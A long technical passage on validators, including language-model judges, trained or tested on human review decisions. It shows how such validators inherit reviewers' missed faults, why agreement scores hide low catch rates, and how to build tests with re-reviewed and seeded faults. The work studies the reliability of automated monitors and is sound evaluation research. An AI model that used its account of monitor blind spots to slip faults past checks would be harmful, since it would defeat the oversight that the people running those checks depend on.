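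The choice of loss can matter too. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, observe that the theorem concerns the number of mistakes, which is hard to minimise directly, so classifiers train on substitutes such as log loss. With some substitutes, the classifier that is best on the corrupted labels may not be best on the correct ones. The two coincide if the loss is symmetric, meaning that the penalties for a given score under the two labels always add up to the same constant. In their experiments, symmetric losses did significantly better on corrupted labels. Log loss is not symmetric, but a sufficiently flexible model trained on it estimates the rejection probabilities, which are in the right order, so the objection mainly concerns models too simple for their data. One drawback of symmetric losses is that the resulting scores cannot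 be converted into probabilities.

If the noise is uniform, the scores also give the reviewers' error rates. The highest score equals the catch rate and the lowest equals the false alarm rate, provided that some items are certainly faulty and others certainly sound. For the example log, these would be 0.136 and 0.002. Menon and colleagues recommend computing the range on fresh items and using the 1st and 99th percentiles, since single extreme scores are unreliable. This method would save the work of re-review if reviewers really missed all faults equally often.

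### Faults that reviewers miss more often than others

They almost certainly don't, because a change that crashes the program at once is easier to catch than one that removes a check. If the catch rate and false alarm rate vary between items, the learned score becomes

f(x) + (c(x) − f(x))·η(x)

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) analyse this general case in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. They note that if the two flip probabilities add up to 1, which here means c(x) = f(x), the second term vanishes and the score no longer depends on whether the item is faulty.

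Suppose that 250 of the 500 faults in the example log are obvious and 250 are subtle, and that reviewers catch 27% of the obvious ones (about 67.5) and 0.2% of the subtle ones (about 0.5). The log's totals are unchanged, with 68 faults caught as before. But the scores are now quite different, because reviewers reject subtle faults at the same 0.2% rate as sound items.

| Item | Score if all faults are equally easy to miss | Score if half are obvious and half subtle |
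|---|---|---|
| Certain obvious fault | 0.136 | 0.27 |
| Certain subtle fault | 0.136 | 0.002 |
| Certainly sound | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Reviewers treat subtle faults and sound items alike, so the labels contain no information for telling them apart, and a longer log would not add any. If the classifier can recognise obvious faults, a threshold just below 0.27 would catch all 250 of them. To catch any subtle faults, the threshold would have to fall below 0.002, and the validator would then also reject all 9,500 sound items. A classifier trained on these labels can reach an AUC of at most 0.75, since obvious faults always score higher than sound items and subtle faults always tie with them.

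A larger model would not help, since the information is not in these labels. If the validator starts from a language model that already recognises some subtle faults, training on the labels may make it worse at recognising them, because almost every subtle fault in the log is in work labelled as approved.

The shortcut of taking the highest score as the catch rate also fails, because the highest score is now 0.27, twice the true catch rate. With 0.27 as the catch rate, the Rogan–Gladen estimator gives a fault prevalence of 2.5% instead of 5%. The faults it leaves out are exactly the 250 subtle ones, and the engineer could not tell this from the log.

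Real catch rates for subtle faults may come close to this extreme. In the hidden-test experiment by Shahidi and colleagues, one team of engineers caught only about 8% of the failing changes. If the same engineers had marked 8% of the correct changes incorrect, a classifier could have learned nothing about such failures from their decisions.

Less extreme differences can still reverse the ranking. For example, one change might have an 80% chance of a fault that reviewers catch 5% of the time, and another a 30% chance of a fault that they catch 27% of the time. With a false alarm rate of 0.2%, the first scores 0.040 and the second 0.082, so the validator ranks the safer change as more suspicious.

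Menon and colleagues identify conditions under which the ranking stays correct even though some items attract more errors than others. Roughly, reviewers must err most on borderline items and less on clearer ones, and the amount by which misses exceed false alarms must not grow as items become more likely to be faulty. These conditions reasonably describe people sorting ambiguous images, such as handwritten digits that could be a 6 or a 7. They are less convincing for code review, where a fault can be clear-cut and still easy to overlook. The missing payment check would be obvious to anyone who looked for it, but reviewers miss it because finding it takes effort, and that effort may have little to do with how certain the fault is once found.

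### Learning reviewers' habits

When false alarms are rare, the learned score is approximately c(x) × η(x), the chance that a reviewer would catch a fault multiplied by the chance that there is one. The log doesn't contain enough information to separate these two factors, either for a single kind of item or for the whole team. A classifier can reduce its loss just as well by learning which items reviewers check carefully as by learning which items have faults.

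Trust in particular authors is a likely example. Suppose that reviewers catch 40% of the faults in newcomers' changes but only 5% of those in long-standing maintainers' changes, which they skim. Even if 5% of each group's changes are faulty, a typical newcomer's change scores five times as high as a typical maintainer's. A maintainer's change that is certainly faulty scores 0.05, the same as a newcomer's change with a 12% chance of being faulty. The author can also be a legitimate clue, since newcomers may make more mistakes, but we can't separate that from the difference in scrutiny using the approval records. Leaving the author's name out of the data may not help, because the classifier may be able to infer it from the coding style or the files involved.

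Timing can have a similar effect. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused planted commands less often late in a session, as they got tired. A classifier trained on such decisions, with position in the session as an input, would rate the same dangerous command as safer later in the session, giving it a score of 0.17 at the start and 0.05 later on.

Evidence from software projects suggests that labelling errors depend on who did the labelling. In *The Impact of Mislabelling on the Performance and Interpretation of Defect Prediction*, Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues tried to predict which issue reports people had wrongly labelled as defects or non-defects. They used nine features, including the size of the related code change and the length of the discussion. Their models did 4 to 34 times better than random guessing on the F-measure, which combines the share of wrong labels found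 with the share of alarms that were right. The most influential feature was consistently how often the same reporter had mislabelled issues before. If wrong labels are this predictable, a classifier trained on them can learn to reproduce them.

### Experiments with real labelling errors

The same study also measured how such errors affect a classifier. It used 3,931 issue reports that other researchers had checked by hand, from the open-source projects Jackrabbit and Lucene. Of the reports counted as defects, 24% in one project and 29% in the other had the wrong label, compared with 1% to 2% of the remaining reports. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues linked the reports to the files that developers changed in response, and trained models to predict which files were likely to be defective. They built three versions of each data set: one with the original labels, one with the corrected labels,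 and one with the same proportion of errors placed at random.

Models trained on the original labels typically had 56% to 68% of the recall of models trained on the corrected ones. Recall is the share of defective files that a model flags, so if a model trained on corrected labels found half of them, one trained on the original labels would find only 28% to 34%. Precision, the share of flagged files that really were defective, hardly changed. A reviewer who checked only the flagged files would therefore see little difference between the two models. Random label errors appeared to do more damage than real ones, so simulations that flip labels at random may exaggerate the harm in some settings.

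These errors were milder than those in the example log, and they went in both directions. Security data is closer to the one-sided case, because projects usually treat a file as safe until somebody reports a vulnerability in it. *Today's cat is tomorrow's dog* (2025) calls such files "assumed negatives" and warns that their labels change as people discover more vulnerabilities, so a model's past performance may not carry over. *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022) searched the supposedly safe files of Mozilla Firefox for hidden vulnerabilities and checked the results against a manually identified set. One baseline method found 45% of that set, but only 2% of the files it flagged belonged to it. These figures show how hard it is to recover missed faults from the data alone, but they measure the search for wrong labels, not the catch rate of a model trained on those labels.

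None of these experiments trained a validator on real perfunctory approvals and then measured its catch rate against independently established faults. The formula for the learned score follows from basic probability, but it takes data to show how much catch rates vary between kinds of fault and how much of the score reflects habit. The nearest available figure is the 32% to 44% loss of recall among the defect models. It comes from data in which fewer than a third of the defect labels were wrong, whereas the reviewers in the example log mislabelled 86.4% of the faulty items.

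## Why agreement with past reviewers misleads

Teams usually test a new validator by holding back part of the review log from training, running the validator on those items, and counting how often it agrees with the reviewer. This takes almost no extra work because the reviewers' decisions are already in the log. But where reviewers approved nearly everything, even a validator that catches no faults will score well.

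### Three validators on the example log

Suppose a team tries three validators on the 10,000 items in the example log. The first approves everything. The second, a perfect imitator, repeats every decision the reviewers made. The third, a detector, catches 90% of the faulty items and rejects 2% of the sound ones.

| | Items rejected | Faults caught | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
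| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Perfect imitator | 87 | 68 | 13.6% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Detector | 640 | 450 | 90% | 2% | 94.0% |

Ranked by agreement, the detector comes last, although it is the only one of the three that finds most of the faults.

The detector's 94.0% agreement with the reviewers assumes that its errors are independent of theirs within the faulty items and within the sound items. Of the 68 faulty items that the reviewers rejected, the detector also rejects 90%, or about 61. Of the 432 faulty items that they approved, it also approves 10%, or about 43. Of the 9,481 sound items that they approved, it also approves 98%, or about 9,291. The detector and the reviewers almost never reject the same sound item. The total is about 9,396 matching decisions.

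The independence assumption hardly affects the result. The detector rejects 640 items and the reviewers rejected 87, so the detector contradicts at least 553 approvals however the errors overlap, and agreement is at most 94.5%. With the least possible overlap, agreement would be 93.1%.

The detector and the reviewers disagree on about 604 items. About 389 of these are faults the reviewers missed, and another 19 are sound items they rejected, so the detector is right in two-thirds of the disagreements. An agreement score treats all 604 as detector errors.

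Very high agreement with reviewers on new items can be a sign that a validator has learned their habits. If reviewers missed faults purely at random, no validator could predict which faults they would miss in new items. Because they catch only 13.6% of faults, approving everything would then give the highest possible agreement, 99.1%. A validator that reliably does better must have found a kind of item that reviewers reject more often than not, so the reviewers must miss some kinds of fault more often than others.

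### Accuracy, kappa and other measures

Papers and dashboards report accuracy, recall or a similar measure more often than agreement. These measures compare the validator's decisions with reference labels, so the result depends on whether those labels are the reviewers' decisions or the truth. In the table below, "faulty" (or "rejected") is the positive class.

| Measure | Reference | Approves everything | Perfect imitator | Detector |
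|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reviewers | 99.1% | 100% | 94.0% |
| | Truth | 95.0% | 95.5% | 97.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | Reviewers | 0 | 1 | 0.16 |
| | Truth | 0 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Balanced accuracy | Reviewers | 50% | 100% | 82.5% |
| | Truth | 50% | 56.7% | 94.0% |
| Recall | Reviewers | 0% | 100% | 70.8% |
| | Truth | 0% | 13.6% | 90% |
| Precision | Reviewers | undefined | 100% | 9.6% |
| | Truth | undefined | 78.2% | 70.3% |

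*Accuracy* is the share of decisions that match the reference, so accuracy against reviewers' labels is the same as agreement with the reviewers. Against correct labels, the detector scores highest, but only 2.6 points above approving everything, because 95% of the items are sound.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the matches that two parties would produce by chance if each rejected items at random at its own usual rate:

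κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The detector rejects 6.4% of items and the reviewers rejected 0.87%, so chance agreement is 0.064 × 0.0087 + 0.936 × 0.9913 = 0.928. Observed agreement is 0.940, so kappa is (0.940 − 0.928)/(1 − 0.928), or about 0.16. A validator that approves everything gets a kappa of 0, so kappa, unlike plain agreement, reveals constant approval.

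*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) compares automatic labels on records of AI agents at work with a human reviewer's labels. One program reported whether an agent had verified a tool's result. It matched the reviewer on 67 of 81 records (82.7%), but its kappa was only 0.29 because the reviewer had found no verification in 75 of the 81. A program that never reported verification would have matched on 92.6%. The reviewer could see the automatic labels and often confirmed all the labels on a record in one step, which probably raised agreement.

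Researchers who study language models as judges have long known about this problem. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 13 automated judges mark nine models' answers to trivia questions. Some judges agreed with people on more than 90% of the answers and still gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human one. Thakur and colleagues prefer Scott's pi, a relative of kappa that estimates chance agreement from the two parties' combined rates, because they found that it separated good judges from poor ones much better than percent agreement did. Using pi instead of kappa makes little difference in the example log, where the detector's pi is 0.14.

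But correcting for chance doesn't fix wrong labels. The imitator has a kappa of 1, and the detector's 0.16 looks like a failure. A low kappa shows that two parties disagree, but not which one is wrong. When Adeniji and colleagues had two more people label a random sample of records without seeing earlier labels, they reached a kappa of only 0.29 with each other.

*Balanced accuracy*, which is one minus the balanced error, averages the catch rate and the share of sound items approved. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing among language-model judges. They argue that kappa and similar measures are wrong for this purpose because they measure how consistent two raters are, not how often a judge is right. In one example, two judges examined 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke the rules. Judge A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while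 judge B missed 36 and raised 69. Judge A had higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%) despite its lower accuracy (85% against 90%).

The argument is based on *Youden's J*, the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, which always ranks judges in the same order as balanced accuracy. If one team's work has 10 percentage points more faults than another's, a judge will reject only J × 10 points more of it. The reviewers in the example log have a J of 0.134, so the gap in their rejection rates would be 1.3 points, compared with 8.8 points for the detector.

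This makes balanced accuracy a good choice for comparing fault rates, but less clearly a good one for a validator that decides what to approve. It weights both classes equally, so at a fault prevalence of 5%, one missed fault counts as much as 19 false alarms. Some teams would set that ratio at 5 and others at 500.

Collot and colleagues also assume a reference set with correct labels. Against the reviewers' labels, the detector's balanced accuracy falls from 94% to 82.5%, still well above the 50% for constant approval. If reviewers miss all faults equally often, the engineer can correct for this with the formula by Menon and colleagues, which requires the share of rejected items that are sound and the share of approved items that are faulty. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that nobody can determine these shares from the corrupted labels alone without a restrictive assumption. The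 re-review described earlier provides both (19 of 87 and 22 of 500), and with them the formula converts 82.5% back to 94%.

The correction fails for the imitator because it repeats the reviewers' errors. It also fails if reviewers miss some kinds of fault more often than others. Take the earlier example in which reviewers catch 27% of the 250 obvious faults and almost none of the 250 subtle ones. A validator that rejects every obvious fault and nothing else has a true balanced accuracy of 75%. Against the reviewers' labels, it scores 87.9%, while a flawless validator scores 86.9% because almost every subtle fault it rejects counts as a false alarm.

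Menon and colleagues prove a related result for label errors whose probability varies by item. If each item's label is equally likely to flip in either direction, with a probability below one half, the classifier with the highest accuracy on the error-prone labels also has the highest true accuracy. They found no such guarantee for balanced error, because the best cut-off then depends on each item's error rate. The accuracy result does not apply to approval logs, where one kind of error is much more likely than the other.

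*Recall* against the reviewers' labels is the share of their 87 rejections that the validator also rejects. Those rejections include the 19 sound items, which a good validator should approve, and omit the 432 faults the reviewers missed. The validator that finds only obvious faults would have a recall of 77.6%, higher than the detector's 70.8%, even though it catches 50% of all faults and the detector catches 90%.

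Measuring against the log distorts *precision*, the share of the validator's rejections that are right, more than any other measure. The detector's true precision is 70.3%, but its measured precision is 9.6% because 578 of the 640 items it rejects carry approval labels. About two-thirds of those 578 items are faults that the reviewers missed. A team that saw only the 9.6% figure would reasonably conclude that nine in ten rejections are wrong, and might abandon the project. It should first have someone carefully examine a random sample of the 578 items.

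The AUC does not depend on a threshold, but for a validator that answers only yes or no, it equals balanced accuracy. The validator that misses every subtle fault therefore also gets a higher AUC than the flawless one when both are scored against the reviewers' labels.

### Language models as judges

Experiments with careful human labels also found high agreement alongside a low catch rate. The judges in two of these studies were general language models that followed written instructions and were not trained on approval logs. These two studies therefore show that agreement can hide missed faults, but not that a validator inherits its reviewers' carelessness.

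*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, about 6,000 items, and found about 7.5% of them invalid. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

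A judge with exactly those rates would be right about 90.7% of the time, whereas accepting everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest catch rate, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge. Its accuracy works out at about 81.5%, so a team that selected by accuracy would discard the judge that found the most errors. The team might have good reasons to do so, because in 1,000 items Gemini would catch about 40 of the 75 invalid ones but wrongly reject about 150 of the 925 valid ones.

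Jain and colleagues also tried combining the judges. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, since most judges accept most feedback. Rejecting an item when at least four of the 14 judges objected raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid items. They relied on the human labels to choose the threshold of four. No voting rule could have caught everything, because each judge accepted more than a quarter of the invalid items.

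Their most accurate method estimates each judge's error rates and uses them to correct the estimated share of valid feedback from each model, much like the Rogan–Gladen estimator. With human labels for five models, its largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 15.8 without any human labels. A team can use the method to estimate how many faults it is missing, but not to identify which items contain them.

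The study covers one task, and newer models have since replaced most of its judges. But Tang and Qu found a similar pattern in November 2026 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna (*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*). A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with a label marking which is acceptable. Linguists use such pairs to test language models, and people normally check the labels. Tang and Qu tested whether a language model could check them instead. They used 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and called a label unsupported if no more than half of those people chose the sentence it marked as acceptable.

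| English pairs | Agreement with the majority of other people | Share of unsupported labels found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.869 | 0.47 |
| Majority of five people | 0.934 | 0.44 |
| Language models choosing a sentence | 0.937 to 0.953 | 0.09 to 0.20 |

Each of the three models found less than half as many unsupported labels as one person did, even though each had higher agreement than a panel of five people. A checker that endorsed every label would have an agreement of about 0.945. Asking the models to rate each sentence separately raised the share of unsupported labels they found to between 0.38 and 0.52, but it also produced many more false alarms and lowered agreement.

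Only 19 of the English labels were unsupported, so the models found roughly two to four of them and one person about nine. Tang and Qu had planned in advance to compare the best model with a panel of three people on the F-measure, and the confidence interval for that difference included zero. The gap was much smaller on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, where the models found 38% to 46% of the 112 unsupported labels and one person found 50%. In Dutch, the models found 15% to 43% and one person 49%. An unsupported label is also not necessarily wrong, because speakers of different dialects may disagree. The English result is therefore a striking example of how agreement can mislead, but weak evidence of how badly language models do in general.

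Other judges have combined high agreement with a high catch rate. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini graded 1,853 answers to factual questions. It agreed with the human labels on 95.3% of them and missed 0.46% of the wrong answers, though it marked 8.5% of the right ones as wrong. Nearly half of the answers were wrong, so the judge could not have reached 95% by accepting every answer.

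*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports a judge of computer code with 94% agreement, a kappa of 0.91 and a recall of 93% for invented software features, on 138 responses labelled by hand. The researchers rechecked every case where their label differed from the judge's, and settled it before calculating the scores. This can only raise agreement, since nobody rechecks the cases where both made the same mistake. Medical testing has the same problem, and the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* includes an example. It also gives separate calculations for agreement and for sensitivity.

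Leniency also differs between models. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests how language models handle human rights, used four judges. Three of them missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, and for one of those three, misses outnumbered false alarms by as much as twenty to one. The fourth judge did not show this pattern. A team therefore has to measure the catch rate of the model it plans to use.

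### A validator trained on analysts' decisions

AACT, the alert-sorting system described by Turcotte and colleagues, learned from past human decisions. The security company Sophos uses it to handle alerts from its customers' networks. Over six months, analysts placed 161,886 of about 1.2 million alerts in investigations, and the rest immediately counted as benign. AACT predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert, and closes it automatically if the predicted probability is low enough.

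Turcotte and colleagues removed the 728,834 alerts that AACT had already closed, to keep it from training on its own decisions. Analysts had investigated 34% of the remaining 474,034, so these labels are far less lopsided than those in the example log. At a threshold of 0.5, the best classifier agreed with the analysts on 87% of alerts and identified 78% of those they investigated. With a lower threshold, it could close 34% of the alerts while missing only 1.5% of those the analysts investigated.

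In live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts over six months and closed 61% of them, with a reported false negative rate of 1.36%. To measure this rate, Sophos sends analysts a sample, from all categories, of the alerts that AACT would have closed, and counts those the analysts decide needed investigating as false negatives. Elsewhere in the paper, the false negative rate is one minus recall. If the live figure follows the same definition, AACT would close 1.36% of the alerts that analysts would have investigated.

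This is a better test than replaying old decisions, because analysts examine current alerts that the system would otherwise have hidden. It is good evidence that AACT rarely closes something an analyst would have pursued. But the analysts are still the reference, so the rate doesn't measure how many attacks they miss. If analysts recognise 80% of real attacks and AACT closes 1.36% of those, about 79% of all real attacks are investigated. If analysts recognise only 50%, about 49% are. The reported rate would be 1.36% in both cases. For the perfect imitator of the example log, it would be zero.

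Turcotte and colleagues do have some evidence from outside the analysts' own judgement. Nearly all of the security incidents behind the wrongly closed alerts also set off other alerts, which AACT passed on correctly. The two exceptions, which people reported afterwards, happened because analysts had mislabelled alerts. They are direct evidence that AACT can repeat its analysts' mistakes, in part because it takes their recent decisions as inputs. Turcotte and colleagues add that customers report most wrong labels before the next round of training. That should help with incidents customers notice, but it does nothing about undiscovered attacks.

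A second test of AACT used public data from simulated networks, where the researchers who staged the attacks knew which alerts the attacks had caused. AACT found 91% of the malicious alerts, and 99% of its warnings were right. However, it had also trained on correct labels, as if the analysts had never made a mistake. The simulation involved no real analysts, so it couldn't measure how much carelessness AACT inherits from them. The live test couldn't measure this either, because AACT learned from real analysts but there was no independent record of attacks to check it against.

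## Building a test with known faults

To measure a catch rate, a team needs faulty items it can identify without relying on the original approvals. It can re-review a random sample of past items, look for items that later caused trouble, or plant the faults itself.

### Re-reviewed approvals

The re-review used to estimate the original reviewers' catch rate also supplies test items. Re-reviewing 1,000 random approvals from the example log would yield about 44 faults (1,000 × 432/9,913), all of which the original reviewers missed. These faults are especially useful because a validator that has learned the reviewers' habits will probably miss them too. The 87 rejections would add the 68 faults that the reviewers caught.

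The two groups need different weights, since the 44 faults represent 432 in the log and the 68 represent only themselves. Suppose a validator catches 11 of the 44 and 60 of the 68. Pooling the groups gives a catch rate of 71/112, or 63%. With the correct weights, the rate is 0.864 × 25% + 0.136 × 88%, or 34%.

Re-review is slow, because reviewers have to recheck about 23 approvals for every fault they find, and the resulting test contains only faults they could recognise. If they overlook a kind of fault, a validator can miss every example of it without lowering its score, and the test counts any example it catches as a false alarm.

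### Reverts, fixes and incidents

Later events can reveal faults that reviewers missed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, traced bugs in open-source projects back to the pull requests that introduced them. They then had ten language models review those pull requests without telling them about the bugs. In its top five comments, the best model, Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, but only 64.2% of those that people found only after merging. A test made only of faults that reviewers had caught would therefore have overstated by about 15 points the model's detection rate for faults they missed. The study has no false alarm rate, because every pull request in it contained a known bug.

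Tracing a bug to its source is error-prone. Yang and colleagues started from each fix and looked up the previous change to the same lines, but that change may only have tidied the code. They used a language model to check 1,168 pairs of fixes and suspected causes, which left 736. They also examined 40 bugs from the finished data set by hand and accepted 37.

Looser rules produce far more wrong labels. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged pull requests by coding agents for 30 days. A later fix touched at least one of the same files for 22.9% of them, but human annotators and a language-model judge confirmed that the fix corrected the original change for only 4.5% of them. An engineer who treated every such fix as proof of a fault would wrongly label about four changes as faulty for each one labelled correctly.

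Reverts are easier to find, but a team may also revert a sound change because it came too early or clashed with other work. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, reports that projects reverted 11.5% of human-written pull requests, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by another agent, Devin. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used the same public collection but kept only popular projects, and found confirmed fixes for 2.3% of human-written pull requests. The apparent fault rate can therefore differ several-fold depending on which outcome is counted.

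Outcomes can supply faulty items for a test, but the sound ones still need re-review, because a missed fault may not have surfaced yet.

Filtering can also remove the hardest faults. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) built review tasks from bugs reported by users of open-source software. A language model first discarded bugs it classified as impossible to infer from the code alone, and further filters kept only those traceable to a single pull request. The filters left 174 of 500 carefully checked bugs, and the best systems found about a third of those 174. This filtering makes sense for comparing reviewers on faults they had a fair chance of finding, but a team estimating how many faults will reach its customers also has to count the discarded ones.

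### How to plant faults

A *seeded fault* is one that someone puts into an item on purpose, as Anthropic did when it inserted dangerous commands into permission prompts. Seeding is the only one of these methods that does not require someone to have found the fault first.

The types of fault should come from the organisation's own incidents, in roughly the proportions in which they occurred. Incidents only cover faults that surfaced, so the team should add any types found in re-review. A published classification can fill gaps. Khojah and colleagues used one to choose the faults they planted in the files for their eye-tracking study. They chose faults that let the code run but make it do the wrong thing, such as a call to the wrong function.

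The fault should be planted in an ordinary item of typical size, with the smallest possible edit. To imitate the payment fault, an engineer might take a 200-line change that adds retries and renames some variables, delete the check against double charging, and make sure the tests still pass. The description should still match the code, and nothing in the wording should reveal the edit.

The test should also include the unaltered copy of each item. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 language models 114 pairs of circuit designs, one design at a time. Each pair had a correct design and a faulty one for the same specification. GPT-4.1 rejected 98% of the faulty designs but also 59% of the correct ones, and judged both designs correctly in only 40% of pairs. A plain classifier gives no reasons, so comparing its verdicts on the two copies is the best way to tell whether the fault caused a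 rejection.

The hosts need careful re-review before anyone treats them as sound. Suppose a team treats 1,000 approvals from the example log as sound, but 44 are faulty. A validator that catches 90% of faults and rejects 2% of sound items would reject about 40 of the 44 and 19 of the other 956. Its measured false alarm rate would be 5.9%, nearly three times the true rate.

Experts who did not plant the faults should then confirm that each one warrants rejection. Suppose 14% of the planted faults were harmless. The same validator, which rejects 90% of real faults and 2% of harmless ones, would then appear to catch only 78% (0.86 × 90% + 0.14 × 2%). Mislabeled faults matter most when the validator is good. In six of the 120 pairs that Mahmud started with, the supposedly faulty design was correct and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half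 of all the faults that the models seemed to miss.

### Flaws planted in research papers and experiment designs

Two benchmarks from 2026 applied most of these steps to research. With one partial exception, the systems they tested were not trained on approval logs, but the methods would work for any validator.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half of them on astrophysics and half on machine learning. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as contradictions, and each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. Each paper had one unaltered copy and three altered copies with up to four errors each, so that no copy had a suspicious number of errors. A language model proposed the edits, and a program accepted an edit only if the paper still compiled and the list of cited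 works was unchanged. The table shows the share of errors that four of the 12 systems found in the astrophysics papers.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 12% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 1% |

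The overall rates for Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built, and GPT-5.5 differ by only about nine points. Most of the difference comes from citations, where Skepthical has to download and read the cited papers. A team choosing between them would learn more from the citation rates than from the overall rates.

OpenReviewer-8B is the partial exception, since its developers trained it on about 79,000 past conference reviews. Even in machine learning, the field of those reviews, it found only 1.7% of the errors. We would expect this if it had learned to imitate reviews without learning to find errors. But the training data may not be the main cause, because the model is also much smaller than the leading models and learned to write reviews, not to approve or reject papers.

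The severity labels did not reliably show how hard an error was to find. Among general errors in the machine-learning papers, the stronger systems found 71% of the subtle ones, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. Many of the "subtle" errors were typos, which are easy to spot, while the "clear" ones included mismatches between a paper's methods and its results. A typo would also rarely justify rejecting a paper, so it is better to have experts judge how much a planted fault matters and to test how hard it is to detect.

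Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the systems on the unaltered copies. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false, though this percentage is not a false alarm rate.

*Tampered ML* (2026), by Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, describes the second benchmark, which has 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. One design in each pair is reconstructed from a published machine-learning paper. The other is an edited version with a single planted flaw, such as an unfair comparison or a leak of test data into training. The median edit changed 2% of the text. Automatic checks removed pairs in which the edit made no difference to the experiment, the flaw was undetectable without the original paper, or the wording revealed the flaw.

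Claude Opus 5 chose the sounder design in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of pairs, where guessing would score 25%. A second experiment is more relevant because a validator sees one item at a time. In it, models scored each design separately, and Opus 5 gave the original the higher score in 68.8% of 1,000 pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Every model did 4 to 19 points worse this way than when it could compare the two designs. On a harder subset, the two models that Ebadian and colleagues tried did better when told that one design contained a flaw, so a test should not give the validator that hint.

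People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 of the planted flaws. From their verdicts, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the items are valid. Among the items that the three strongest models in an earlier comparison had all failed, only 52 of 79 were valid. In most of the doubtful cases, the reviewers agreed that the edit changed the method but saw it as a reasonable alternative or a trade-off. A team with limited time should therefore first recheck the faults that its validator missed. It should also recheck some that the validator caught, so that it doesn't correct errors in only one direction.

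### How many faults a test needs

For a catch rate p and a margin of error d at 95% confidence, the usual formula for the number of faults is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

The required number of faults is largest when p is 0.5. For a margin of five percentage points, it is then 3.84 × 0.25/0.0025, or about 385. If the team expects a catch rate near 90%, about 139 faults are enough. With the 44 faults from 1,000 re-reviewed approvals, the margin could be as wide as 15 points. Finding 385 faults by re-review would take about 8,800 approvals, most of the example log, so a test of this size will usually need seeded faults.

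Sixty faults of each type are enough to estimate the catch rate for that type with a margin of error of at most 13 percentage points. Fewer are enough to expose a complete failure. If the true catch rate were 5%, the chance of missing all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so a validator that catches none of them probably has a catch rate below 5% for that type.

These figures assume that the faults are independent. Deleting the same payment check from 385 similar changes would reveal little about how well the validator catches other faults. The test also needs plenty of sound items, because most of the queue is sound and even a small false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. With 1,000 sound items, a measured false alarm rate of 2% has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points.

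### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If a validator gives reasons, a team may want to count a fault as caught only when the reasons identify it. Reading hundreds of explanations is tedious, so teams often have a language model judge them. People can check a sample of its verdicts to measure its *sensitivity*, here the share of real catches that it recognises, and its *specificity*, the share of real misses that it recognises. The corrected catch rate is

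(measured catch rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction uses the Rogan–Gladen estimator again, applied to catches instead of faults. Suppose the judge counts 270 of 385 planted faults, or 70%, as caught by a validator. People examine 100 real catches and 100 real misses and find that the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. The corrected catch rate is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or 67%.

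*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from the human checks. In this example, it runs from 59% to 75%, whereas an interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 66% to 75%. The paper suggests starting with about ten checks of each kind, then devoting the remaining checks to whichever kind would narrow the interval more.

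In the research-paper benchmark, three language models decided by majority vote whether a review had found each planted error. One of the researchers rejudged 132 of these cases, all from a single paper, without knowing the panel's verdicts. The researcher agreed with the panel on 127 and rejected a catch that the panel had credited in the other five. Taking the researcher's judgments as correct, the panel had a sensitivity of 100% (41 of 41) and a specificity of 94.5% (86 of 91). Correcting for the panel's errors at these rates lowers Skepthical's catch rate from 70.6% to 69%.

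For OpenReviewer-8B, the same correction gives about −5%, which is impossible, so the panel must have given it undeserved credit less often than it did the other systems. A judge's error rates can depend on which validator it is judging, so a team should estimate them separately for each one.

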